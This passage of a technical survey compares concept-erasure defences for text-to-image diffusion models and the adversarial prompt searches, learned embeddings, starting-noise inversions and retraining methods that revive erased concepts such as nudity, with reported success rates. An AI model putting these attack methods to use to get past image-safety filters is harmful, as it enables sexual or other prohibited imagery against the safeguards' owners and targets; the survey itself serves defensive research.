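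The safeguard may also have to work without access to the model's weights or activations, as when a company builds on someone else's hosted model. Zhang and colleagues designed DiSCO for this situation. When a detector flags a picture, DiSCO adds words to the prompt and keeps the additions that make the pictures look more like 25 safe examples and less like 25 unsafe ones. On fixed prompts, this cut the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%.

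That result is less impressive than it looks because DiSCO runs only when NudeNet has flagged the first picture, and Zhang and colleagues also used NudeNet to score the final pictures. Withholding every flagged picture would have given a success rate of 0% by the same measure. DiSCO's advantage over withholding is that the user gets a picture instead of a refusal, but it has to generate 180 quick trial pictures for each flagged prompt.

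### Do attackers need the weights?

Some of the highest success rates against erasure come from searches that require the model's weights, which users of a hosted service don't have. Kim and Qi call such access rare but still consider these attacks essential for stress tests. Wei, Yuan and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the finished images as the most realistic kind, and the one with the hardest task. If they are right, UnlearnDiffAtk's 83% success rate against ESD overstates the danger to a hosted service.

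The results from Gong and colleagues support this objection for some safeguards but not others. SneakyPrompt, which needs only the target's responses, was less successful than UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD and MACE. But against SLD it succeeded in 69.0% of pictures, compared with 37.5% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 52.5% for P4D. It was also the most successful of the three against SafeGuider. The starting prompts differed, so these comparisons are rough, but they show that withholding the weights doesn't guarantee a low success rate.

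A related objection is that many searches produce gibberish, which a simple filter could reject. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) answer both objections in *Erased but Exploitable* with a search that uses only the generated pictures and writes readable prompts. It restored the concept 97.8% of the time on average across five erasure methods, using about 32 pictures per prompt. They scored the results with a detector that the search hadn't used, which makes it less likely that the prompts only fooled the search's own detector. Because the search needs so few pictures, a limit on requests would have to be strict to stop it.

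These results come from erased models without the other protections of a commercial service, such as a filter that checks the finished picture. A readable prompt can get past a text filter, but the picture still shows the blocked concept, so a good picture filter could catch it.

Steering may also do better than erasure against readable prompts. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers only a few attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that the researchers identified as carrying unsafe content into the picture. They tested the method on everyday descriptions that contain no forbidden words but lead to forbidden pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, none of the resulting pictures showed violence and 3% showed nudity. However, the researchers chose which heads to steer using other prompts written by the same procedure. The rates were still no higher than 9% on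 plain unsafe prompts and on published attacks that the method had not been fitted to.

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) found that successful violations are rare on current commercial image generators. A new automated search had a success rate of at most 13% after human checking, and earlier methods fell to almost zero.

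## Training against adversarial prompts, and reusing the result in other models

Attackers may search for inputs that revive an erased concept, so a developer can run the same search first and train the model to resist the inputs it finds. This is adversarial training, which researchers first used to make image classifiers harder to fool. Several erasure methods now use it. Some of them change only the text encoder, so other models that use the same encoder can load the edited copy.

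### Alternating search and repair

Training alternates between two steps. In the search step the weights stay fixed, and an optimiser looks for extra text vectors a that make the edited model treat the concept c as the original model did:

minimise over a: ‖ε̂(c, a) − ε̂_frozen(c)‖²

In the repair step the vectors stay fixed, and the weights θ change so that the same input leads to ESD's training target:

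minimise over θ: ‖ε̂(c, a) − target‖²

In the earlier ESD example, the original model predicted 0.20 for the empty prompt and 0.30 for the concept, and the target was 0.10. Suppose the edited model now predicts 0.10 for the concept's name, but the search finds vectors that bring the prediction back to 0.28. The repair step adjusts the weights until those vectors also give about 0.10, and the next search has to find different vectors that bring the concept back.

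The search works on vectors, which can represent any word, because an optimiser can change numbers gradually but can only swap whole words. Most vectors don't match a word, so training also covers inputs that nobody could type.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, applied this alternation to concept erasure. They leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, the eraser, which corrects the output of each cross-attention layer and has 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. A penalty discourages corrections outside the region where the concept is forming. To test the method, they erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrases for each. The table shows how often a detector found the object.

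| Method | Erased object, plain prompts | Erased object, paraphrases | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 96.1% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| ESD | 17.1% | 39.9% | 75.9% |
| UCE | 17.1% | 42.4% | 81.6% |
| Receler | 14.9% | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Adversarial training accounts for less than half of Receler's lead over ESD on paraphrases. Without the search step, the eraser and its penalty lowered the rate to 26.3%. Cars still appeared for 62% of the paraphrases.

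### Why AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder

AdvUnlearn applies the same alternation to a model's own weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, began by adding a search step to ESD, which made the model harder to attack but spoiled its pictures. They then added a penalty for changing the predictions for harmless prompts r:

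γ · mean of ‖ε̂(r) − ε̂_frozen(r)‖²

Each update uses five harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" an everyday object, from a list of 243. The table shows the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under a new UnlearnDiffAtk search.

| Method | Part retrained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with a search step | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
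| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

In the U-Net, the penalty restored image quality but removed most of the added resistance to attacks. In the text encoder, AdvUnlearn achieved a much lower attack success rate at about the same FID, but its CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.290, so the pictures matched their prompts less well. ESD in the text encoder reached 3.52%, but its FID of 59.10 means the pictures were badly damaged, so the low rate is not a real improvement.

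The encoder is also much smaller than the U-Net, so there is less to retrain. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining only its first layer was enough for objects and artistic styles, but that for nudity, resistance to adversarial prompts kept improving as they retrained more layers.

Training is still slow. Each update includes 30 search steps and takes 78.57 seconds, so the full 1,000 updates take about 22 hours on one graphics card. A faster version with a single search step takes 12.13 seconds per update and has an attack success rate of 28.87%.

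### A better target in AEGIS

In *AEGIS*, Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues (2026) changed the target of the repair step. Their method shares only its name with the AEGIS that steers attention heads. They found that using ESD to erase "nudity" changed the model's predictions for "naked" considerably but had little effect on those for "sexual" and "erotic". They argue that one word may lie far from the centre of a concept, and that pushing the model away from that word leaves the rest of the concept intact.

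AEGIS therefore runs a second search, for vectors b that better represent the whole concept:

minimise over b: ‖ε̂_frozen(b) − ε̂(c)‖² + ‖ε̂_frozen(b) − ε̂_frozen(c)‖²

The result replaces the concept's name in ESD's target, which becomes ε̂_frozen(∅) − η · [ε̂_frozen(b) − ε̂_frozen(∅)].

AEGIS also does without a list of harmless prompts. Instead, it limits how far the weights move from their original values. Let d be the change in the weights so far and g the gradient of the erasure loss. If following g would take the weights still further in the direction of d, AEGIS removes some of that part:

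g′ = g − ω · (g · d / ‖d‖²) · d

With d = (1, 0) and g = (−3, 2), ordinary training would step in the direction (3, −2), further from the original. With ω = 1, the corrected gradient is (0, 2), so the step keeps only its vertical part, (0, −2). Training starts with ω = 0 so that erasure comes first, and raises ω later.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity to 8.45%. Its FID was 17.43, compared with 16.70 for the original model. Without the new target, the attack's success rate was 52.11%, so most of the gain came from that target. AEGIS runs only one step of each of its two searches per update, so it should need less compute than the full AdvUnlearn.

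The published comparison overstates AEGIS's advance over AdvUnlearn, however. Fengpeng Li and colleagues list the attack success rate of AdvUnlearn's U-Net version (64.79%) with the FID of its text-encoder version. Compared with the text-encoder version, AEGIS has a lower attack success rate for nudity (8.45% rather than 21.13%), the same rate for churches (6%) and a higher rate for Van Gogh's style (12% rather than 2%). AEGIS also did less well when they trained it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded for nudity 26.76% of the time. They suggest that the different encoder and training data make concepts in 2.1 harder to separate.

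### S-GRACE and a cheaper search

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, set out to reduce the cost of the search step. A search is most accurate when it averages the model's errors over many noise levels, but each one requires another run of the denoiser. AdvUnlearn saves time by using one random sample per search step. S-GRACE, the method from Yin and colleagues, uses one sample for the whole search and makes up for the lost accuracy with the text encoder's own knowledge of the concept:

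minimise over a: ‖n − ε̂(zₜ, t, a)‖² + λ · [1 − cos(E₀(c), E₀(a))]

Here a is the whole input, n is the noise in a half-finished picture of the concept, and E₀ is the original text encoder. The second term keeps the search close to the concept's original meaning. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 73.94% of the time without this term and 12.68% with it.

The repair step doesn't run the denoiser at all. It trains the edited encoder E to minimise the average, over eight search results, of

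[1 + cos(E₀(c), E(a))] + α · [1 − cos(E₀(a), E(a))]

plus β times the average of ‖E₀(r) − E(r)‖² over 16 harmless phrases r. The first bracket pushes each revived input away from the concept, and the second keeps it near where it started, so that it ends up as something similar but permitted. If the original vectors for a and c have a cosine of 0.9 and α is 1.2, as in the experiments, the best compromise between the two brackets has a cosine of 0.57 with the old vector for a and only 0.15 with the concept. Setting either α or β to zero reduced the attack success rate to 0% but destroyed the pictures.

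The table compares methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, STEREO, also trains against revived concepts but uses a different attack to revive them.

| Method | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 92.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.34 | None |
| ESD | 14.00% | 26.06% | 75.00% | 80.00% | 30.12 | 40 minutes |
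| Receler | 26.76% | 1.10% | 31.20% | 42.25% | 31.02 | 90 minutes |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75% | 16.90% | 19.72% | 21.13% | 29.30 | 1,170 minutes |
| STEREO | 3.52% | 7.75% | 29.58% | 30.99% | 30.23 | 40 minutes |
| S-GRACE | 2.11% | 5.63% | 14.79% | 12.68% | 29.44 | 4 minutes |

S-GRACE's clearest advantage is its speed. Its lead over AdvUnlearn under UnlearnDiffAtk is 12 pictures out of 142, which could be due to chance. Both methods retrain the encoder, and they have the lowest CLIP scores in the table. The attack success rate rose from 12.68% to 23.94% when the harmless phrases came from Llama 3, a smaller language model, instead of GPT-4.

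S-GRACE did much worse on broader concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 37.62% of the time for violence and 73.47% for illegal activity. The repair step can only remove a concept that the search step finds, and when Yin and colleagues generated pictures from the search results for these two concepts, the pictures consistently strayed from the subject.

### Loading an edited encoder into related models

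Yin and colleagues loaded S-GRACE's encoder, which had been trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress nudity, into Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen. Hobbyists made the last two by training Stable Diffusion further. Zhang and colleagues had already run the same test with AdvUnlearn's encoder. The table gives UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates and, in brackets, the share of successes that each encoder removed.

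| Model | Unprotected | S-GRACE encoder | AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (training model) | 100% | 12.68% (87% removed) | 21.13% (79%) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 22.70% (76%) | 16.20% (83%) |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 43.97% (51%) | 61.27% (32%) |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 23.24% (72%) | 42.96% (48%) |

Both encoders kept most of their effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but on DreamShaper S-GRACE's removed only about half of the successes and AdvUnlearn's removed a third. All four models have the same architecture, so these losses come from differences in the weights alone. They probably occur because both methods run their search through the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The encoders learn to block the inputs that revive nudity in that model, but a denoiser with different weights may respond to other inputs.

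Reusing S-GRACE's encoder in other models did little harm to their ordinary images. On DreamShaper, the CLIP score fell from 31.75 to 30.79 and FID improved slightly, from 21.50 to 20.06.

Yin and colleagues also retrained one of SDXL's two text encoders. On the I2P prompts, the nudity rate fell from 11.33% to 5.42%, compared with 10.27% for ESD. They did not run an adversarial search on SDXL, so the result does not measure resistance to attack.

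### Text Encoder Alignment

Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), from Farashah and colleagues, trains the text encoder against a discriminator, a small classifier that predicts from the text vectors whether a prompt contains the unwanted concept. It does not search for revived concepts. The reasoning is that if a trained classifier can't detect the concept in the vectors, the image network can't either.

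Training uses pairs of prompts. A language model wrote 50 prompts that contain nudity and, for each, five harmless versions called anchors, which keep the scene but add clothes, for example. The discriminator D looks at one token's vector h at a time and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the token comes from a prompt with the concept. It learns by minimising

mean over concept prompts of −log D(h) + mean over anchors of −log(1 − D(h))

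The encoder then takes its turn and minimises

λ_adv · mean over concept prompts of −log(1 − D(h)) + λ_pres · mean over anchors of [1 − cos(h, h₀)]

The first term is smaller when the encoder fools the discriminator. A token with D(h) = 0.9 adds 2.30 to the average, while a token with D(h) = 0.5, which is no better than chance, adds 0.69. The second term, the preservation loss, keeps the vectors for harmless prompts close to their original values h₀.

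The discriminator has to process every token, including harmless ones, because the encoder mixes information about a word into the other tokens' vectors, as Lu and colleagues found with "puppy". When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the tokens that name the concept, the success rate for MMA-Diffusion prompts rose from 1.20% to 28.30%. The exact wording of the anchors mattered much less. The rate was 4.00% with anchors that deleted the offending word.

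### The risk bound and its assumptions

Farashah and colleagues support this design with a mathematical bound on how often the edited model will draw the concept:

risk on concept prompts ≤ risk on harmless prompts + ½ d

Here d measures how well the best available classifier can separate the text vectors of the two groups. Each classifier labels some share of each group as containing the concept, and d is twice the largest difference between those two shares that any available classifier achieves. Suppose harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier labels 65% of the concept prompts and 35% of the harmless ones as containing the concept. Then d is 2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.60, and concept prompts can produce nudity at most 1% + 30% = 31% of the time.

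The proof treats the image network itself as a classifier. Any threshold t sorts text vectors by whether the network draws the concept from them with a probability above t. If no classifier can separate the two groups by more than 30 percentage points, neither can this one at any threshold. Averaging over all thresholds gives the bound.

The argument assumes that the image network stays frozen and that the available classifiers include those based on its behaviour. The second condition is hard to meet. TEA's discriminator has two layers and processes one token at a time, while the image network processes the whole prompt through billions of parameters and may respond to differences that the discriminator misses. Farashah and colleagues also measured the separation with a linear classifier and found that it fell at every layer of the encoder, but a classifier this simple can only underestimate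 d.

A further result shows that training has a stable end point at which the two groups of vectors are identical. The result assumes a discriminator of unlimited power and an encoder flexible enough to merge the groups without disturbing the harmless prompts. It doesn't show that two passes over 250 pairs are enough to get there.

More importantly for robustness, the bound concerns an average over a given population of concept prompts, while an attacker looks for the worst prompt, possibly far outside that population. The bound is a good reason to try the method, but evidence that it resists attack has to come from experiments.

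### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5

The table shows the share of pictures in which NudeNet found nudity. DES is another method that retrains the text encoder.

| Model and method | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no suppression | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 31.45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 29.17 |
| DES | 1.50% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 30.48 |
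| TEA | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 30.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, no suppression | 43.30% | 37.97% | 47.11% | 32.25 |
| SAFREE | 23.10% | 26.58% | 25.62% | 31.88 |
| DES | 17.70% | 32.91% | 23.97% | 32.12 |
| TEA | 5.40% | 6.33% | 10.74% | 31.13 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the three encoder methods are too close to rank by resistance. TEA trains in about 5 seconds, compared with about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn by the same researchers' estimate, and its pictures match their prompts better. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA removed between 77% and 88% of the nudity, much more than SAFREE or DES, but it had the lowest CLIP score of the three.

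All of these prompts come from fixed sets. Farashah and colleagues also searched for new adversarial prompts, but only on version 1.4. After they erased ten celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered an erased celebrity in 2 of 50 pictures with TEA, compared with 3 with AdvUnlearn and 46 with ESD. Recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%.

### Reusing the encoders in FLUX.1

FLUX.1-dev uses the same CLIP ViT-L and T5-XXL text encoders as Stable Diffusion 3.5, so Farashah and colleagues could load the edited versions into it without further training. The table gives the NudeNet and LlavaGuard results.

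| Prompts | NudeNet, original encoders | NudeNet, TEA encoders | LlavaGuard, original encoders | LlavaGuard, TEA encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.90% | 12.20% | 11.50% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 48.10% | 46.84% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 13.22% | 20.66% | 0.83% |

The 48.10% for Ring-A-Bell led the researchers to inspect the pictures, and they found that NudeNet had wrongly flagged clothed people. They don't say how many of the flagged pictures were false alarms. If they used the 79-prompt list, NudeNet flagged 38 pictures and LlavaGuard 13. NudeNet therefore flagged at least 25 pictures that LlavaGuard did not, but human labels would be needed to tell which was right more often.

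Detector errors probably don't explain the whole difference between the two backbones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NudeNet flagged 5 of the 79 pictures made with the TEA encoders. On FLUX.1-dev, LlavaGuard flagged 13, even though it flags fewer pictures than NudeNet on every prompt set for that model. The same edited encoders therefore seem to protect FLUX.1-dev, but less well than they protect the model they came from.

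### Whether an encoder edit works on any model

Farashah and colleagues call TEA model-agnostic because it never changes the image network. The method can be refitted to different backbones, but with different settings. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they used higher learning rates than for 1.4, doubled the weight of the adversarial term, and trained a separate discriminator for each of the three encoders.

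An edited encoder can be reused only in models that accept that type of encoder. Z-Image and Infinity use other encoders, so neither can load an edited CLIP or T5-XXL. Even in compatible models, a reused encoder usually removes much of the concept, but how much depends on the image network, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than "model-agnostic". On FLUX.1-dev, the TEA encoders removed 82% of the nudity for MMA-Diffusion prompts and 33% for Ring-A-Bell prompts, as measured by NudeNet. Measured by LlavaGuard, the reductions were 97% and 65%.

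Retraining TEA for FLUX.1-dev might not help. Its training runs only the encoders, not the image network, so the same pairs, settings and starting weights would produce nearly the same encoders. The developer would have to change the settings or include the image network in training. One possible reason for the weaker result is that CLIP has a smaller role in FLUX.1-dev, so its edited output does less to counteract any trace of the concept that T5 lets through.

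Farashah and colleagues report no FID or CLIP score for harmless prompts on FLUX.1-dev, so it is unknown whether the protection makes ordinary pictures worse. They also ran no new attack search against the protected model.

### Attacks left out of training

In tests, how well adversarial training protects against attacks not used in training depends on whether the attacker has to use words.

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with four attacks that differ from the search used in its training. Three of them produce text that someone could type. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 21.13% of the time, PEZ 3.52% and PH2P 5.63%. The fourth attack, CCE, learns a new text vector from pictures of the concept and inserts it directly into the prompt. It succeeded 39.44% of the time for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh's style and 36% for churches, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 2% of the time for Van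 Gogh's style and 6% for churches.

S-GRACE has the same weakness. Yin and colleagues measured a success rate of 59.86% for CCE against S-GRACE and 57.75% against AdvUnlearn, but only 5.63% against STEREO, which trains on vectors produced by CCE. UnlearnDiffAtk, however, succeeded more often against STEREO (30.99%) than against S-GRACE (12.68%). S-GRACE's training search has much the same objective as UnlearnDiffAtk, so each method did best against the attack that resembled its training. This strongly supports the objection, though the exact rates are uncertain, since Fengpeng Li and colleagues measured only 14.08% for UnlearnDiffAtk against STEREO.

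CCE matters less for a hosted service that accepts only text. Protection against text attacks extends beyond the training examples, but unevenly. Huang and colleagues trained Receler without any prompts from Ring-A-Bell or P4D. Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity in 1.1% of Receler's images, compared with 49.5% of UCE's, but they produced violence in 59.2% of Receler's images. P4D prompts produced nudity in 31.2% of Receler's images.

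TEA is further evidence against the objection, since it reached rates similar to AdvUnlearn's on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without training on any attacks. But UnlearnDiffAtk, the fresh search used against it, doesn't account for how TEA works. An adaptive attack could search for prompts whose text vectors a discriminator classifies as harmless but that still make the image network generate the concept.

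A model that resists attacks may still fail on ordinary wording. AdvUnlearn's models generated the erased object for about a quarter of Saha and colleagues' prompts, all of which named the object.

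## Whether a blocked concept is hidden or gone

When a search brings a blocked concept back, researchers often conclude that erasure had only hidden it. The argument has three steps:

1. The edited model doesn't draw the concept for ordinary prompts.
2. Some other input makes the same model draw it.
3. Therefore the model still has the knowledge, and the edit only blocked the usual route to it.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this argument. It introduced the CCE attack, which learns new text vectors that revive erased concepts, and concluded that the concepts "still persist, albeit remapped to new embeddings".

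The first step of the argument is often only partly true, because many edited models still draw the concept for some plain prompts. Those images already show that the model retains the concept, without any search, so the argument matters mainly for models that don't draw it when given plain prompts.

The second step depends on the detector, so a handful of recoveries may be false alarms. Such errors can hardly explain a rise from a few per cent to 90%.

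The third step has the largest gap because it assumes that a model without knowledge of the concept would not have drawn it from the same input. A model that can draw horses and human torsos may be able to draw a centaur without ever having seen one, and a strong search could find the input that combines them. The input can also encode the picture itself, and the model needs less knowledge as the input contains more information. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a learned text vector has 768 numbers and the starting noise has 16,384, as many as the compressed picture.

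### A model that never learned the concept

The right control is a second model with the same architecture, trained on the same data except for pictures of the concept. Suppose a search recovers the concept in 60% of attempts on the erased model. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts on the control, most of the recoveries depend on knowledge that survived the erasure. If it succeeds in 55%, the search can produce most of them without that knowledge.

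Training a whole model for each concept would be very expensive, so researchers have tried cheaper substitutes.

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a network with random weights, which had learned no concepts. The study ran the denoising process backwards from a picture to find a starting noise, then forwards from that noise with an empty prompt. Classifiers still recognised Van Gogh's style in 48% of the results and Taylor Swift in 86%. By the usual reasoning, these results would mean that the network contained both concepts.

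In an extreme case, this would happen if a network always predicted zero noise. Each backward step would only shrink the picture's latent, and each forward step would enlarge it again. The "starting noise" would be a faint copy of the picture, with no contribution from the network.

Xiang and colleagues detect such cases by the size of the latent. When a picture with latent z₀ mixes with real noise, the expected squared length of the result is

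ᾱ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ) · 16,384

where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. If ‖z₀‖² is 12,000 and ᾱ is 0.25, the expected value is 3,000 + 12,288 = 15,288. A shrunken copy of the picture has only the first part, 3,000. When the researchers penalised paths that fell far below the expected value, the recovery rate on the random network dropped to 0% for both concepts.

This rules out one kind of false recovery, but a random network is a much weaker control than a model trained on everything except the concept. A trained model has learned general features of faces, brushstrokes and buildings, which may be enough to rebuild a particular face or church that was not in its training data.

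Another substitute is a concept missing from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) includes a harmless test of this kind with Sprigatito, a cartoon character the model wasn't trained on. Prompting alone never produced it. This is some evidence that users can't easily assemble an unknown character from parts by describing it, although ordinary prompting is a much weaker test than an automated search.

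### Disrupted guidance or lower likelihood

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two accounts of what erasure does, in place of the choice between hidden and gone. In the first, erasure disrupts the guidance that leads from a prompt to the concept. In the second, erasure makes the model less likely to generate the concept whatever the prompt, and the published version adds that this may remove the concept entirely.

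An edit that disrupts guidance can produce the same result as one that lowers a concept's likelihood. As a simplified example, suppose 1% of the pictures a model makes without a prompt show a church, and the prompt "church" multiplies the odds by 1,000. About 91% of pictures from that prompt would then show a church. An edit that disrupts guidance might reduce the multiplier to 1, so the rate falls to 1%. An edit that lowers likelihood might leave the multiplier alone but reduce the unprompted rate to one in 100,000, which also gives about 1% with the prompt.

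If an attacker finds a new input that multiplies the odds of a church appearing by 1,000, the first model goes back to drawing churches in 91% of its pictures, while the second draws them in only 1%. But an input that multiplied the odds by 100,000 would bring churches back in half of the second model's pictures, so the two models differ only in degree.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three artistic styles. Two of the methods are new here. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting the concept. Task Vector trains a copy to get better at it, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The researchers include creators of ESD, UCE and Task Vector, so they were partly evaluating their own methods.

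The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. For "extra noise", the researchers used the original prompt but added more random noise than usual at each denoising step. For "finishing a picture", the unedited model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. The last column shows how well the models still drew unrelated concepts.

| Method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned text vector | Extra noise | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
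|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

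The extra-noise results are the best evidence that UCE and ESD leave the concept in place, because random noise contains no information about churches or chainsaws. The researchers made several pictures and kept the one closest to the concept, which raises the rates. But with the same selection, the rates for STEREO and gradient ascent stayed below 3%, so selection alone can't explain rates of 20% or 30%. Even a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step brought the concept back in 14% of pictures with ESD-u, 21% with ESD-x and 18% with UCE.

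An edited model's ability to finish a picture that the unedited model started is weaker evidence that it retains the concept. The layout forms in the early steps, so the unedited model has already placed the object. This may partly explain STEREO's 21.2% rate, since the rate was only 3.2% when the unedited model ran five steps.

In a further test, the models filled in a missing part of a picture of the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, but it judged the whole picture, most of which came from the original. The final version of the study also steers the latent with a small classifier trained to recognise the concept. This revived concepts in some models that had resisted the other tests, but the small classifier adds its own information about the concept, so the edited model may need to retain less of it to produce the image.

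The images that edited models draw in place of a blocked concept are another clue to whether it is hidden or gone. If guidance still works but the concept has become unlikely, the model should draw something similar to it. As Lu, Kriplani and colleagues strengthened the edits, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one substitute, while ESD's substitutes varied more. The researchers acknowledge that disrupted guidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

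They conclude that most existing methods disrupt guidance, which fits UCE and ESD well. Gradient ascent comes closest to removal, while the results for STEREO and Task Vector vary by test. These three methods also damage unrelated concepts more than UCE and ESD do. But general damage can't explain the whole difference, because gradient ascent's accuracy on unrelated concepts was about 30% lower than UCE's, while its rate with learned text vectors was 99% lower.

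### Text prompts, learned vectors and starting noise

M-ErasureBench, by Weng and colleagues, compares three kinds of input: text prompts, text vectors learned from reference pictures, and starting noise calculated backwards from such pictures. They calculated the vectors and the noise on the erased model, which requires its weights, and separately on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone can download. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found the erased object. The rows for starting noise use an empty prompt.

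| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Text vector from the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Text vector from the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise from the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise from the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's adversarial training protected it from Ring-A-Bell prompts and from vectors learned on the original model, but not from attacks through the starting noise. Weng and colleagues think the results suggest that erasure mainly disrupts the link between text and image.

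The high rates for starting noise are weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than they seem. UCE edits only the matrices through which text enters the denoiser. With an empty prompt, the edited model should behave much like the original, so noise that produces an aeroplane in one will usually produce an aeroplane in the other. The 95.2% rate therefore mostly confirms that UCE changed what it was designed to change. Backward calculation can also rebuild a picture even in a random network, so none of the starting-noise rates can measure surviving knowledge without a control.

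Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, used a stricter test that also measures how plausible the starting noise is. If erasure has made churches unlikely under a model, the model should need unusual noise to draw one. They measured how far the likelihood of the noise for pictures of an erased concept was from that of ordinary random noise, and divided this by the same distance for everyday photographs. A ratio of 1 means pictures of the erased concept need noise no more unusual than the photographs do. Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, the highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes with ESD, and many were close to those of the unedited model.

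These results show that the pictures remain within the model's normal range. They don't show where the model's ability to produce them comes from, because Rusanovsky and colleagues count a picture as remembered even if the model can produce it only by generalising from other things. A picture of a church could therefore count as remembered even if the model's training data contained no churches.

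### Retraining an erased model

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether brief retraining would reverse UCE and ESD. They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then retrained the models in two ways. One reversed ESD's objective to push the model's predictions towards the erased concept. The other used DreamBooth, a common method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object.

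| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

Liu and Zhang timed retraining for one object, and it took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. They conclude that erasure suppresses a model's ability to draw a concept without eliminating it.

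Some odd results don't show in the averages. For example, after UCE, the model still drew golf balls in 68.5% of pictures. DreamBooth lowered this to 15%, so it evidently did more than reveal what the model had retained.

Retraining can add a concept to a model as well as reveal a hidden one. A model that had not been trained on the character Sprigatito could generate it after further training on 200 pictures. DreamBooth also supplies pictures of the concept. The reversed ESD objective, as published, seems to take its target from the original model, although Liu and Zhang also describe it as drawing on signals within the erased model.

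Success after retraining is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The speed of relearning would be better evidence if compared with that of a model that had never seen the concept, but Liu and Zhang had no such control. For example, if an erased model relearned churches from five pictures and a model that had never seen a church needed 200, the difference would measure how much knowledge the erasure left behind.

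*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining the weights with a method that learns from an unerased copy revives erased concepts in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev. For someone who has downloaded the weights, it makes little practical difference whether the knowledge was still in the model before retraining.

### Resistance to every tested prompt

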